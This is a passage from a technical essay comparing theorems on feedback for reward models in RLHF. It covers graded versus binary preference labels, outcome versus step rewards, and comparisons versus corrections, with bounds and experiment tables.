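The average is 0.8 each time, but finer grades vary less around it. The proof uses the fact that a binary label is equivalent to a graded label plus a coin toss. For a grade of 0.75, toss a coin that lands on "better" 75% of the time. The toss leaves the average loss unchanged because the loss is linear in $Z$, and it adds noise that a reward model may fit by accident. Liu and colleagues express this through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise:

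$$\text{Rad}_{\text{exact probability}} \le \text{Rad}_{\text{graded}} \le \text{Rad}_{\text{binary}}.$$

Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is.

In their experiment, a reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the preference probabilities, and the researchers drew labels from these for two smaller reward models. This is the accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test, averaged over five runs:

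| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, all four kinds of label gave results within about half a point of each other. The simulated grades were designed to be right on average, but real annotators' grades may not be. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and made a quarter, half or three quarters of them ties. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by between −1.2 and +1.7 points, with no consistent pattern.

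These grades don't necessarily solve Zhao and colleagues' problem. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, so the grade measures agreement. If everyone prefers a direct solution to a careful one because it is a little neater, the correct grade is 1, the same as when a right answer is compared with a wrong one.

Grades that measure the size of the difference would help more. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) studies elections in which voters and candidates are points in space and voters want a nearby winner. When the exact relative strength of every preference is known, the worst-case loss is a factor of 2, or √2 with two candidates. The best candidate can still lose, because relative strengths don't measure how much each voter has at stake overall.

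### One total for the chain, or a reward for each step

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use numerical rewards, so the problem with rankings doesn't arise. They compare data that gives a reward for each of $H$ steps with data that gives only the total. Their method fits a reward model to the totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

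Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average that the fitted reward model predicts. With $n$ recorded chains, the error is at most on the order of

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, between how often the pair occurs under the new policy and how often it occurs in the recorded data.

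Totals can be enough to choose between steps, even if the reward model scores one step too high and another too low and the errors cancel. Suppose a problem has two ways to derive an equation and two ways to solve it, and the data contain all four combinations. If the reward model scores one derivation 0.3 too high but gets all the totals right, it must score both solutions 0.3 too low, and therefore the other derivation 0.3 too high. The errors then cancel in every combination, including those the new policy prefers, and they don't affect the choice between the two derivations.

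The general proof extends this idea to $H$ steps. If the reward model's totals are accurate, its errors before and after any situation that the recorded data often reach must be nearly constant. The old policy rarely reached the other situations, and the new policy can reach them at most $C$ times as often, so they have little effect.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than step feedback, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. Those factors can be large. For a fixed error, the number of chains in their bound is proportional to $H^3$, so going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies it by 1,000. Fewer chains may be enough, since this is an upper bound. But because the conclusion holds only up to such factors, it is compatible with the gains from step labels that Lightman and colleagues measured.

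Coverage is a bigger problem for language models. The argument relies on different chains passing through the same situation, as when two derivations arrive at the same equation. If the situation is everything written so far, chains that begin differently never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that $C$ then essentially becomes the coverage of whole chains. If the new policy doubles the probability of its choice at each step, $C$ is at least 1,024 for 10 steps and about $10^{15}$ for 50. Standard guarantees for step rewards contain the same coefficient, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but neither guarantee is of much practical use when $C$ is this large.

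The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the same step rewards a step labeler would give. A check of the final answer breaks this assumption when a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, as in the face-mask problem. More answer checks won't reveal the false step, because they test only the final answer.

The recorded data must also already contain good behavior. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that collects its own data. Outcome rewards are still enough when some fixed dataset could cover every policy reasonably well. They also constructed two-step problems that don't meet this condition. In these problems, the number of samples needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number $d$ of reward parameters, but with step rewards it grows only with $d^2$. Ignoring constants, $d = 20$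 would require about 485 million samples with outcome rewards and 400 with step rewards.

Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step rewards from final results. The right reward for a step is its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. Suppose a model solves the earlier fraction problem 60% of the time, and this chance stays at 60% through two correct steps, falls to 5% after the faulty equation and reaches 0% after the wrong answer. The advantages are 0, 0, −0.55 and −0.05. On average, the advantages along a chain add up to the final reward minus the starting chance of success, so maximizing their sum also maximizes success.

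Jia and colleagues prove that using the chance of success as the reward for each step can train the wrong policy. For example, if the chance of success stays at 0.6, a model could restate the problem three times and collect 0.6 each time, while the advantage of restating it is 0. The automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd* are closer to the chance of success than to the advantage. This distinction matters less when a reward model only selects among finished solutions.

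### Comparisons and corrections

Larian and colleagues' theorem concerns a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, $r(\xi) = w^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a whole course of action and $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up its features. Learning the reward means finding the weights $w$. If $\xi^+$ is better than $\xi^-$, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0,$$

which rules out every set of weights on the wrong side of a line or plane. A correction does the same, with the corrected version as $\xi^+$. But a correction starts from the same situation as the original, whereas a comparison can involve any two courses of action. Every correction is therefore also a possible comparison. With unlimited, error-free feedback, the weights that survive all comparisons form a smaller set:

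$$H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{correction}}.$$

Suppose answers are judged on two features, correctness and brevity, and that answers to one question differ only in correctness while answers to a second differ only in brevity. Corrections can show that both features are good, which leaves a quarter of the possible weights. Comparing a correct answer to the first question with a brief answer to the second also shows which feature matters more, which leaves an eighth.

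RLHF normally doesn't compare answers to different prompts. Both answers in a preference pair start from the same prompt, as do an answer and its correction. According to the appendix to Larian and colleagues' paper, the proof needs at least two starting points and a comparison between them that the corrections don't already imply. If every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the two kinds of feedback impose the same constraints in the unlimited case, and the theorem no longer gives either an advantage.

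In the researchers' grid simulation, comparisons did better than corrections when feedback was limited. The simulation used 1 to 20 pieces of feedback and repeated each setting 100 times. More comparisons kept narrowing the possible weights, while more corrections soon helped little. The comparisons could also involve different starting points, which makes the result hard to apply to RLHF.

The theorem also doesn't cover the main advantage of corrections for language models, which is that a correction always supplies the right answer, even when the policy rarely does. It assumes that every possible course of action is available for comparison, but in RLHF, labelers usually see only what the policy has written. If the policy gives Williams's death correctly in 1% of its answers, only about 2% of sampled pairs contain a correct answer, and the other 98% compare two wrong ones.

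Larian and colleagues' simulated agent can work out the best behavior once it has the reward weights. A language model that knows the reward perfectly can recognize a correct answer, but it still has to produce one before the reward can reinforce it. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, this takes about $1/p$ attempts, whereas a correction can train the model directly. The theorem describes how feedback identifies a goal, but much of a correction's value may lie in showing the model how to reach it.

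### How the results fit together

The four theorems compare different things, and the conflicts mostly disappear once their assumptions are side by side.

| Result | Feedback compared | Assumption that matters most for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Rankings and numerical scores | The strength of a preference is hidden |
| Liu and colleagues | Binary and graded comparisons | Grades are right on average |
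| Jia and colleagues | A total for the chain and a reward for each step | The data cover what the new policy will do |
| Larian and colleagues | Comparisons and corrections | Any two courses of action can be compared |

Whether comparisons of whole chains can lead to a nearly optimal policy depends on the noise in the choices. Jia and colleagues extend their result to preferences by assuming Bradley-Terry choices, and show that enough comparisons can lead to such a policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not. Jia and colleagues' error bound contains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. Raising $V$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 27,000. With a larger range, the better answer wins more predictably, so the choices contain less information about how much better it is. When the choices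 become completely predictable, they give only rankings, and Zhao and colleagues' theorem applies.

None of the four results covers error-type labels such as "factual error", which aren't rankings, scores, step rewards or corrected answers. Such labels could enter Larian and colleagues' framework as features, with $\Phi$ counting the errors of each type in an answer and $w$ giving the penalty for each type. Wu and colleagues' reward has a similar form, and in principle developers could fit its weights to comparisons between answers instead of searching for them.

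In that framework, feedback can determine the weight of a feature only if the answers differ in that feature. Feedback on a set of prompts whose answers never contain faulty logic therefore can't determine how heavily to penalize it. Larian and colleagues prove a version of this for environments, showing that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment exposes differences that the first doesn't. The theorem takes the features as given, so it doesn't address whether a person or a model can identify the error types correctly, or whether naming them helps a model reason.
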